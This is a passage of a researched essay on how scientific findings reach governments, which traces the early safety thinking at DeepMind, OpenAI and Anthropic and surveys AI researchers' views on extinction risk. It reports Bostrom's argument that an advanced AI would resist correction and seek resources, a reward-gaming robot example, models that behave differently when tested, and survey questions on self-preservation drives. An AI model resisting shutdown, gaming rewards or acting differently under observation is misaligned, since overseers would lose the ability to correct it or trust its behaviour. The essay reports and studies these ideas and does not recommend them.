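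The comparison probably exaggerates the value of connections, though. Asatani and colleagues chose the 258 because they had so many policy citations, mostly over the same years, so their lead partly reflects how they were chosen. The pairing also didn't account for the quality of each paper. Still, it is easy to believe that somebody who has sat on an IPCC panel for three years can get a paper read at the UN.

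AI had no such group. In data science and AI, 3.5% of authors accounted for the same 30% share, and the 300 most prominent did not form a connected core. No single organisation led in citing AI research either. Asatani and colleagues think a scattered field like this offers more varied advice but takes longer to combine it. A tight network can give governments a quick, clear answer but may keep outsiders' findings from them, much as the dominant biologists in Azoulay and colleagues' study deterred newcomers. The data end in 2023, before the first edition of the international report on AI safety. That report may be creating for AI the kind of group that the IPCC created for climate science.

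### Papers that both parties cite

A finding can also reach one party in a legislature but not the other. In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) collected citations from US congressional hearings and committee reports and from 121 American think tanks with a political leaning. For every paper with at least two such citations, they checked whether both sides had cited it.

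Some papers would be cited by only one party by chance, so the researchers built a baseline by shuffling the party labels at random while keeping the number of citations to each paper the same. If party made no difference, 14.08% of the papers would have been cited by both sides. The actual figure was 6.70%. Shared citations were most common on subjects such as monetary policy and healthcare. Computer science had only 20 to 25% of the shared papers expected by chance.

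Republicans and Democrats may have been interested in different parts of computer science, so this doesn't show that they disagreed about it. Furnas and Wang also assigned each congressional document to the party that controlled the chamber, so a paper that a minority party's witness brought to a hearing counts as the majority's. The congressional documents stop with the Congress that ended in January 2021, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

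The papers that both parties cited were older than papers on nearly identical subjects that only one party cited, and less likely to be preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. Furnas and Wang take this as a sign that the parties converge on research once evidence has built up. If the pattern holds for AI, both parties will be less likely to cite a new preprint on what last month's model can do, and the findings they do share will tend to concern models that are no longer in use.

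### Telling mayors what works

When a finding goes unused, citation records don't show whether an official never saw the paper, disbelieved it or had nobody to act on it. An experiment can separate these explanations by showing the finding directly to the people who decide.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with local governments in Brazil. In the first, which was about beliefs, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. Each official then learned where a study of such a programme had taken place and how many people had taken part, and could buy the result with tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average the officials gave up tickets worth about 36 dollars, so they placed some value on research. Some of them received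 the result for free.

Afterwards the officials stated their beliefs again. The change fits a simple formula:

new belief = (1 − π) × old belief + π × study result

Here π is the weight an official gives to the study. It averaged about 0.3, so an official who had expected a gain of 10 points and read that the study found 4 would lower their estimate to about 8. Roughly a quarter of the officials didn't change their estimates at all. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials gave more weight to results that confirmed what they already thought.

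The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but by less than statistics would justify. Random error shrinks as the number of participants grows, so under standard assumptions the ratio π/(1 − π) should rise in proportion to a study's size. A study from Colombia was 10.9 times as large as one from Jamaica, but the officials' ratio was only 1.8 times as high. An American national study was 37.9 times as large as one from Michigan, and the ratio was 5.4 times as high. Hjort and colleagues can't tell whether the officials trusted the small studies too much or the large ones too little.

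Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied the same problem with about 400 people at workshops and headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Hjort and colleagues report that this study, like their own, found that officials paid too little attention to how precise a result was. Vivalt and Coville's participants responded more to good news about a programme than to bad news, while the Brazilian officials in Hjort and colleagues' study responded about equally to both, although the Brazilian estimate for large studies is imprecise.

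The second experiment tested whether telling mayors about research on tax reminder letters changes what their governments do. Several randomised trials had found that such letters work, and in Peru a simple version raised compliance by 10%. The researchers randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors attending a national convention in late 2016 and invited them to a 45-minute session on this research. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked officials in the mayors' municipalities whether their governments were sending reminders.

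Attending the session made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send reminders. Among municipalities that were not invited, 32% sent them. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the average increase across all invited municipalities was nearly four points.

Younger mayors were more likely to attend, but there was little evidence that the session's effect depended on a mayor's characteristics, which again counts against blaming slow uptake on the age of leaders. The tax officials' beliefs changed along with the mayors', so the information had reached officials below the mayor, and they had retained it for more than a year.

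It is less certain that the research itself persuaded the mayors. The session may instead have worked by reminding them that people weren't paying their taxes. Hjort and colleagues think this unlikely, because the mayors who attended didn't take up another common tax policy, financial incentives for paying. The researchers concede that a plain recommendation from the same presenter, without any studies to support it, might have worked just as well.

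### Cities that tested a measure and then dropped it

The mayors learned about other people's research. One might expect a government to respond more strongly to an experiment that its own staff helped to design and that tested its own residents. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) studied 73 such trials in 30 US cities in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*. The cities ran them between 2015 and 2019 with help from the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that advises governments on "nudges", small changes in wording or presentation that affect what people do.

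In one trial, the city sent some people with unpaid traffic fines its usual letter and others a simpler one, then recorded who paid within three months. On average across the trials, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the city wanted from 15% to about 17%. Starting in March 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues asked every department involved whether it was using the version it had tested.

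The cities adopted the measure they had tested in 27% of trials. That rate isn't unusually low. Comparable studies listed by DellaVigna and colleagues found that 24% of innovations funded by the US government's aid agency reached more than a million people, and that China's government extended 54% of its regional policy experiments to the whole country. It was more surprising which measures the cities kept. The table gives the share of trials that led to adoption, with and without various advantages.

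| Possible advantage | Adopted without it | Adopted with it |
|---|---|---|
| The trial found a statistically significant benefit | 25% | 30% |
| The effect was in the top third, not the bottom third | 17% | 38% |
| The city was one of the larger ones | 22% | 32% |
| A city employee who had worked on the trial was still there | 19% | 33% |
| The city was already sending the letter or email before the trial | 12% | 67% |

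Only the last difference was statistically significant. Cities were almost as likely to adopt a measure that had failed in its trial as one that had clearly worked, but they were more than five times as likely to keep a change to an existing letter as a new letter. They dropped two new letters or messages that had each improved results by more than 20 percentage points.

DellaVigna and colleagues had asked researchers and nudge specialists to predict the results. The forecasters predicted 32% overall adoption, which was close to the actual rate. But they largely overlooked the main obstacle, which was the lack of an existing letter. They expected having one to raise the chance of adoption by 11 percentage points, and the actual increase was 55.

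DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia, the tendency of an organisation to keep doing what it already has a routine for. If a city sends a letter about unpaid fines every month, somebody already has the job of sending it, and adopting the result means pasting in a new text. If the letter existed only for the trial, nobody has that job once the trial ends. Cities that failed to adopt a new letter had stopped sending anything, rather than choosing another version. The gap was just as wide for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, so money doesn't explain it. Nor does some cities being better run, since the gap also appeared between trials within the same city.

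The cities chose which letters to test, so the comparison isn't itself an experiment. Departments may have been keener on the letters they already sent, for reasons the data don't show. But the gap remained after DellaVigna and colleagues allowed for policy area, staff seniority and other differences. They found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the Brazilian data. The information session seemed to have more effect in municipalities that already sent taxpayers some kind of message, though the figures can be read another way.

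They also asked city officials what would help them adopt a successful nudge. Officials in departments that had dropped one and officials with no connection to the trials both ranked priority from decision-makers near the top, above staffing costs, funding and training. Both groups ranked stronger evidence and simple reminders near the bottom. The cities got about a third of the improvement they would have had from adopting every nudge that worked.

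Evidence did matter in two ways. Six of the adopted measures came from trials that had compared several new versions, and in five of those six the city chose the version that had worked best. After 22% of the trials, cities also reported using the idea behind a nudge for another purpose or running more experiments. They reported this more often when the result was statistically significant, while having an existing letter made no clear difference. This conceptual use seems to depend on the quality of research more than direct adoption does, but the evidence for it is weaker because the departments reported it themselves.

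### From reminder letters to AI risk

AI safety rules should be harder for governments to adopt than tax letters. The letters were cheap and politically harmless. A mayor could order them without asking a council, and in the American trials, lawyers and politicians had raised any objections before the trial began. A rule that makes AI companies test for dangerous capabilities forces them to spend money and time, and they can lobby against it. Such a rule also usually needs a majority in a legislature. A similar session on a costly AI law would therefore probably achieve less than the ten-point gain in Brazil. Ministers and chief executives who can act alone are more like the Brazilian mayors than legislators are.

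Evidence about AI safety also differs from the evidence in these experiments. A city can send a letter to half of the people who owe fines and count the payments three months later, but nobody can run a trial to find out whether a law prevents a rare catastrophe. The Brazilian officials also saw one study at a time, at an event arranged by an organisation they trusted, with nobody there to dispute it. A legislator who hears that a model can help attackers will soon hear from someone else that the test was unrealistic. These experiments don't show how officials weigh such conflicting evidence.

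They still suggest useful things about how officials form beliefs. If officials hardly distinguish between small studies and large ones, a capability evaluation that ran a handful of attempts may worry them almost as much as one that ran thousands, and carefully repeating an evaluation may reassure or alarm them less than it should. If Vivalt and Coville are right that officials accept good news more readily than bad, officials will also be quicker to accept that a safeguard works than that it has failed. The conflicting result from Brazil makes that second prediction much less certain.

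The American trials apply best to AI, because they isolate a cause of delay unrelated to whether officials believe the evidence. The departments had helped to produce the evidence, and many of them still didn't act on it. Governments are unlikely to do better with AI findings, where the evidence is weaker and the remedy more expensive. A convincing result made little difference in those cities, which gives researchers reason to doubt that one more convincing test will produce a rule.

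An institute that already runs cyberattack tests on each major model can add one based on the cyberattack finding as easily as a city changes the wording of a letter it already sends. A regulator that has never tested a model would have to hire people, negotiate access with the developer and decide who will read the results. It may well do all this once, as a pilot, and then let it lapse, as American cities did with almost nine in ten new letters.

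On this view, one benefit of founding an AI institute is that it gives governments a routine for taking up later findings, regardless of what its first staff believe. The same reasoning favours adding questions about AI to things governments already do, such as buying software or collecting reports of cyberattacks. The danger is that officials will take up findings that fit the existing forms over more important ones that don't. For example, a procurement questionnaire has an obvious place for a question about data protection, but not for the discovery that models behave differently when someone is testing them.

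Governments can also overcome inertia when leaders decide that something is urgent, as they did during the pandemic, when citation lags shortened. City officials said they most needed leaders to make adoption a priority, and a serious AI incident might lead them to do so for a time. But leaders turn to other issues, and staff leave. Adoption was lower where the people who ran the trial had left, though that difference could be due to chance. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest planning for adoption when designing a trial. For an AI test, that would mean deciding before the pilot starts who will run it on the next model, and with what budget.

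## Company founders hear the argument before governments do, 2010 to 2022

American cities dropped most of the new letters they had tested because nobody had the job of sending them. By contrast, a new company has no routines yet, so founders who already worry about a danger can address it in the first contracts and bylaws. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each did some version of this between 2010 and 2021, when no government had a rule about that danger.

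The founders were acting on an argument, since nobody had yet built a system dangerous enough to test. The best-known version is in *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Bostrom argued that machines might one day far exceed human intelligence, possibly soon after matching it. A very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, including a worthless one. Whatever the goal, the machine would usually be more likely to achieve it if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off, so it would have a reason to resist correction. People would therefore need to learn how to control such a machine before they built it, though every step of this argument is open to dispute.

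### DeepMind

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, gave a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do intellectual work as well as a person can. The conference was run by a small non-profit that worried about machines smarter than people. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the investor who funded the conference. Thiel went on to provide £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised, though he had told the previous year's summit that he mostly feared the new technology would take too long to arrive.

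Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg already accepted the argument. He had written a thesis on superintelligent machines in 2008, and the non-profit behind the summit had given him a prize. In a 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance that human-level AI would quickly lead to human extinction at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", adding that nobody had a good estimate. According to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, he later spent much of his time on hiring, so someone who accepted the argument was choosing new staff, much as existing professors choose new ones in Akerlof and Michaillat's model.

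Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whose fund invested in DeepMind's later rounds, took the argument to other audiences. In August 2011 he told a scientific conference in Copenhagen that an AI superior to humans would wipe them out. An audience member who wrote about the talk in the blog post *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011) liked Tallinn and wished they had something intelligent to tell him, but didn't know much about the topic. Most of the audience had no connection to it.

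Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014. Hodson reports that the two sides had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would put DeepMind's core AGI technology, if it ever existed, under the control of an Ethics Board. *Book review*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, adds that Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, was the keenest of the founders to press Google for such a board.

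The agreement seems to have changed little in practice. Hodson's account of its legal force comes from one anonymous source, and DeepMind wouldn't answer questions about it. According to later press accounts, the board first met in August 2015 at SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk. Musk took part, although he had already agreed to help start a rival laboratory. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more independence.

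### The book and the two meetings

Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, writing that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised the book on his blog in February 2015 and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a second post he asked governments to require safeguards. He thanked several people for reading drafts, especially Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who would later lead Anthropic.

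Many of the key people had met in Puerto Rico that January at a meeting organised by the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit that Tallinn had helped to found. The institute invited Bostrom, Musk, all three DeepMind founders, Google's top lawyer and Ilya Sutskever, who later became OpenAI's chief scientist. It kept journalists out. Participants drafted an open letter calling for research on making AI safe, and Musk gave the institute $10 million. By July the institute had awarded grants to 37 projects.

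A second meeting, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of those who voted on it. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another was that systems that improve themselves should be subject to strict controls. Hassabis, Sutskever and Musk signed the principles, which did not commit them to any specific action. California's legislature endorsed the principles in a nonbinding resolution in August 2018, which is close to symbolic use.

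The Puerto Rico meeting probably did more, because it brought company founders and safety researchers together before the founders had settled their plans.

### OpenAI's first emails

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' emails that became public as a result of Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no, and if so, he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology for the world.

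By 24 June Altman had a fuller plan. Safety would be "a first-class requirement", and a group of five (Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires) would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious. The plan also included a public letter on regulation, which Altman wanted to hold back until the laboratory was running. Musk replied the same day that he agreed with all of it.

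On 20 November, Altman proposed that the bylaws require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' employment contracts refer to this rule. Musk replied within two hours, objecting to the pay arrangements and the link with YC but not to the rule. The Verge describes another exhibit, in which an email to Musk mentions a "second key" for dangerous releases. Musk answered that governance was critical because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

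OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December, 200 days after Altman's first email. Three weeks later, somebody warned Musk that giving AI software away, which the founders had been promoting in interviews, might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message, so four people in all received it. Sutskever replied 48 minutes later that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for now, partly because it helped recruitment. Five minutes later, Musk replied, "Yup."

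### Safety staff, a charter and a breakaway

Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 to lead its work on safety. That June he and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which restated a philosophical worry as practical problems for engineers. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes, and researchers could study this kind of failure with existing systems. DeepMind was also building a safety team, whose early members included Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. In 2017 researchers from both companies, including Legg and Amodei, published a method for training a system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better.

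Donors came to the subject at about the same time. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* was a deliberately shallow overview of a topic the charity evaluator hadn't examined before. In 2017 GiveWell's offshoot Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and another OpenAI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. The two researchers therefore had informal access to a member of OpenAI's board.

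In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would judge whether a project qualified. In February 2019, the company withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing possible misuse, then released it that November.

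Anthropic's founders already knew the argument, because several had worked on it for years. Seven former OpenAI leaders founded the company, according to KTVU's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*. Amodei, who became its chief executive, has since said that it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. The founders set up the company as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit. Tallinn led the first investment round of $124 million in May 2021. Anthropic says it had trained a first version of its model Claude by the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it.

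### Why so few steps were needed

At all three companies, the people who heard the argument had the power to act on it. Altman could propose the rule on dangerous releases without winning a vote, and there was no existing rule to amend. A founder who accepts an argument can hire a safety researcher the next day, so the first four stages of uptake may take a week.

Technical training also helped. Legg and Sutskever built learning systems, so they could judge for themselves whether such a system might find an unintended way to earn its reward. A minister would have had to ask an adviser, who might well have called the whole subject science fiction.

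But shared training didn't guarantee agreement. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, knew as much about AI as Musk did, yet Musk said in an interview quoted in the comments on *OpenAI Email Archives* that OpenAI existed because Page wasn't taking AI safety seriously enough. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had plenty of AI researchers and could have changed his company's policy quickly, but in 2016 he called Musk's fears "hysterical". The argument can reach a company's leader quickly whether or not the leader accepts it. The three companies also make founders look more receptive than they typically are, since people who took AGI seriously were unusually likely to found companies to build it.

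Speed also had a drawback, because nobody on these email threads had to hear from the public, an opposing expert or a lawyer for the other side. A legislature's procedures are slow partly because they require lawmakers to hear from such people.

### What governments were doing

Governments heard the argument sooner than the founders' story suggests. In October 2016, about two years after Bostrom's book, a White House committee discussed the argument in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The committee agreed with most experts in industry that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. It reasoned that the right near-term policies, dealing with existing safety and security problems and funding longer-term research, were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified.

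This judgement was defensible, since no model in 2016 could write a reliable page of text. The committee's reasoning fails if the larger danger needs its own rules, such as tests before release, but nobody at the time, including the founders, could have offered a test for loss of control. The committee also asked officials to watch for AI milestones and report them to senior leaders, but the administration left office three months later.

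Musk made the case in person to US state governors in July 2017. He called AI a fundamental risk to human civilisation and asked for regulation before it was too late. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, was surprised that Musk wanted rules before anyone knew what they were dealing with. He replied that the government should first learn about the technology.

By then national strategies had begun to appear, and most were about growth. Canada launched one in March 2017 with C$125 million for research and talent. China followed in July with a plan to lead the world by 2030, which called for AI to be safe and controllable but was mostly about industry. The Chinese plan gave OpenAI's founders a reason to grow. Musk sent his co-founders an article about it and wrote that it might be another reason to change course. Greg Brockman, another founder, replied with a path from non-profit to for-profit to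 "government project", with no date for the last step.

The table shows how far the main official texts dealt with general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and with loss of control.

| Text | General-purpose models | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| White House report, October 2016 | Discussed general AI as a distant prospect | Considered, then set aside for current policy |
| OECD principles, May 2019 | No separate treatment | Systems should be safe in normal use and foreseeable misuse; members added a clause on overriding them in 2024 |
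| US National Security Commission on AI, March 2021 | Little; mostly defence, intelligence and competition with China | Testing of government systems, and human authority over nuclear weapons |
| European Commission's AI Act proposal, April 2021 | No category for them | People overseeing high-risk systems must be able to stop them |
| UK National AI Strategy, September 2021 | Mentioned AGI | Government took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI seriously, but put no duty on developers |

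The American commission's chair, Eric Schmidt, had been Google's executive chairman when the company bought DeepMind, and he invested in Anthropic within three months of the commission's final report. Senior figures from Microsoft, Amazon and Google's cloud business also sat on the commission, so ignorance doesn't explain its priorities. Congress had asked for advice on national security, and both parties already supported competing with China.

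Tallinn was one of 52 members of the expert group that the European Commission appointed in June 2018 to advise it on AI. The group's draft ethics guidelines that December included a section on longer-term concerns such as AGI, with a note that members had found it highly controversial. In the final version of April 2019, the section was reduced to a short passage, with a footnote that many people thought such systems unrealistic. Tallinn's position had hardly changed since Copenhagen, but although he had needed nobody's permission to invest in DeepMind, in Brussels he needed the agreement of dozens of people who had good reasons to talk about discrimination and privacy instead.

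Two years later the Commission proposed an AI Act that regulated systems according to their purpose. Software that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, while most video games would face no new duties. OpenAI's GPT-3, which had been available for almost a year, was hard to classify this way because the same model could rank applicants, write computer code or chat. EU governments began adding provisions on general-purpose AI in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the release did not prompt them to start. They agreed on their version of the Act in December 2022, six days after the release.

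### Belief or convenience

The founders' quick acceptance of the argument is less impressive if they accepted it because it suited them. If AGI is coming anyway and is dangerous in the wrong hands, the responsible thing is to build it first, which is what they wanted to do. The argument also helped them recruit. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that the new staff were joking that DeepMind's job offers didn't have "do the right thing" on their side.

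Musk took a version of this complaint to court, accusing Altman and Brockman of exploiting his support for a charitable project to get rich. In testimony covered by PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI’s beginnings in trial*, he said he was excited at first, then lost confidence, and by late 2022 felt betrayed. OpenAI maintains that a non-profit seemed right at first but couldn't attract enough capital. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026), so the verdict doesn't show which account is right. Musk also owned a competing AI company, so he was not a neutral witness to his former partners' motives.

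The emails are some evidence that the founders were sincere, because they worried about AGI in private as well as in public. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk, whose money they needed, that they opposed any structure in which he could become a dictator through AGI. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. People who used the argument only for publicity would have had little reason to risk their funding over it, though the two men were also bargaining over their own share of control.

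Both explanations may be true, since people often come to believe what suits them. The founders readily accepted that AGI was possible, important and better under their own control, but they were much slower to act on the argument against racing. Bostrom had warned that a race would tempt developers to neglect safety, yet OpenAI's founders treated DeepMind as an opponent from the start.

Most of the safety measures don't show whether the founders were motivated by safety or self-interest, because the measures served both. Becoming less open keeps dangerous methods from unscrupulous people and trade secrets from competitors. DeepMind's Ethics Board would have kept the company's founders in charge of their technology. The 2017 training method made systems easier to steer and later helped make ChatGPT successful. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude is better evidence of concern for safety,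 because the company gave up an early lead in the market, but the account of its reasons is Anthropic's own.

Cases where safety and self-interest conflicted would be better evidence of whether founders accepted the argument because it was convenient. The most convincing would be a dated internal record of leaders cancelling or delaying something profitable because of a danger outsiders didn't know about, since they could expect no credit for it. OpenAI's promise to help a rival that is ahead would be a similar test if the company ever had to keep it. If leaders repeatedly loosened safety commitments as soon as those commitments became expensive, that would suggest convenience. If people with the same training but nothing to gain from building AGI accepted the argument about as often as the founders did, convenience would explain much less.

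## Leading AI researchers divide over risk, 2021 to 2026

University researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI, have much of the founders' training but less to gain from building AGI. Ministers, legislators and company boards choose many of their technical advisers from this group. If these researchers accept safety findings only after someone has taught them the subject, an official who consults a typical AI expert will often hear that there is no hurry.

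### Familiarity and concern

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed people with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Of the 3,030 people they contacted, 524 answered at least part of the survey in autumn 2019. The team described AI safety research broadly, as work that makes systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. They then asked some of the respondents how familiar they were with it, from 0 to 4, and how much priority it should have "relative to today", from −2 (much less) to 2 (much more).

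Only 3% of respondents were not familiar with safety research at all, and 15% were very familiar with it. When asked about its priority, 68% wanted it raised and 5% wanted it lowered. A 2016 survey had found 47% in favour of raising it, but that survey defined safety research more narrowly, so the change in wording may explain part of the rise.

Respondents' familiarity with AI safety was only weakly related to the priority they gave it. Each extra point of familiarity went with 0.1 points more priority, so somebody who had worked on AI safety would typically score 0.4 points higher on priority than somebody who had never heard of it, on a scale spanning four points. Familiarity accounted for only 1 or 2% of the variation in priority, and Zhang and colleagues did not count the link as statistically significant after adjusting for the number of relationships they tested. Familiarity did predict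 support for seriously discussing a paper's possible harms before publishing it.

Despite their technical training, the researchers rated alignment as less important than the public did. Asked how important it was to make sure that AI systems are "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", they gave an average of 2.35 out of 3, while American adults gave 2.55.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a somewhat stronger link. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at a leading conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

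Field asked respondents how well they knew particular terms. The table shows the share who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

| Term | Meaning | Share with little or no knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | How to supervise systems that become more capable than people | 58% |
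| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Logistic regression | A basic statistical method | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | A standard principle for training models | 43% |

Instrumental convergence is central to Bostrom's argument, but only 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 70% of academics had little or no knowledge of it. Some may have known the idea but not its name, since about half of all respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. The 43% result for a standard principle of their own field also suggests that some respondents didn't recognize the terms.

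Field sorts the experts' opinions into two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other sees advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will try to preserve itself.

He identified the camps from answers that tended to go together. Such correlations would also appear if people were spread evenly between unworried and very worried, so they don't show that there are two separate groups. Many respondents gave mixed answers. Some 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

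The safety researchers, however, did stand apart. These are average scores from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
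| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them answered these questions. Academics and people in industry mostly gave similar answers, which is some evidence that researchers' views don't simply follow their employers' interests.

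### Which causes which

People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Field suggests that much scepticism may come from not knowing the research. If he is right, governments could reduce disagreement among their advisers by giving them the research to read.

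The correlation has other possible explanations. People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Safety researchers also know the terms from their job, and many chose the job because they were worried. Even a few of them can affect the result. If they scored 2.5 points higher on familiarity than everyone else, and familiarity made no difference to anyone else's opinion, the safety researchers alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2.

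A survey can also create a link that doesn't exist in the wider profession. Suppose familiarity and worry are unrelated among 1,000 researchers, with 250 in each of the four combinations. If 30% of those who are both familiar and worried answer the survey, but only 10% of everyone else, the sample will contain 75 familiar people who are worried and 25 who aren't. The 50 unfamiliar respondents will split evenly between worried and not worried. The survey will therefore show worry among 75% of familiar respondents and 50% of unfamiliar ones, purely because of who replied.

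An experiment can avoid these problems. Field randomly assigned his respondents one of four short readings and asked for their opinions before and after. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's passage the most convincing.

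Field takes this as a sign that the two outlooks are hard to change. But only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also doesn't show what a term-long course on AI safety would do.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has better evidence on whether concern depends on having studied the subject. It surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey as the largest of its kind. The researchers estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and said how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than people. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, those who had thought about these impacts little or very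 little gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as the whole group.

That is hard to reconcile with the idea that only people who know safety research well take the risk seriously. It also makes it unlikely that the 5% came from worried people being more likely to respond. The result is weaker evidence about how much studying safety changes opinions, because people tend to choose round numbers and two groups with the same median can differ a lot in their higher estimates. Some who said 5% may also have meant "very unlikely" and had a much smaller probability in mind.

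### How worried researchers are

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published papers in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 people.

The median estimated chance of extinction or similar disempowerment had risen from 5% to 10%, and the average was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in the 2023 round, between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the wording.

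Respondents also expected powerful AI sooner. AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for a 50% chance fell from 2061 in 2016 to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. These dates shouldn't be taken too literally. When AI Impacts instead asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098, and nobody fully understands the difference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, adds that people who are optimistic about the field's potential may be over-represented.

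Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the framing of the risk question encourages people to see AI as an existential threat. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" without suggesting any answer. Only about 3% in both academia and industry named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment or control. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%).

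Karanam calls this a corrective to media hype, but both surveys could be right. A homeowner may think their house has a 10% chance of flooding this century and still worry most about the mortgage. Neither sample is ideal, and AI Impacts puts the London survey's response rate at 4%.

Researchers disagree widely about how fast AI should develop. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 34% said a faster global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 29% chose the current pace and 34% a slower one, according to Portfolio. They agreed much more about research, with 72% wanting more work on AI safety.

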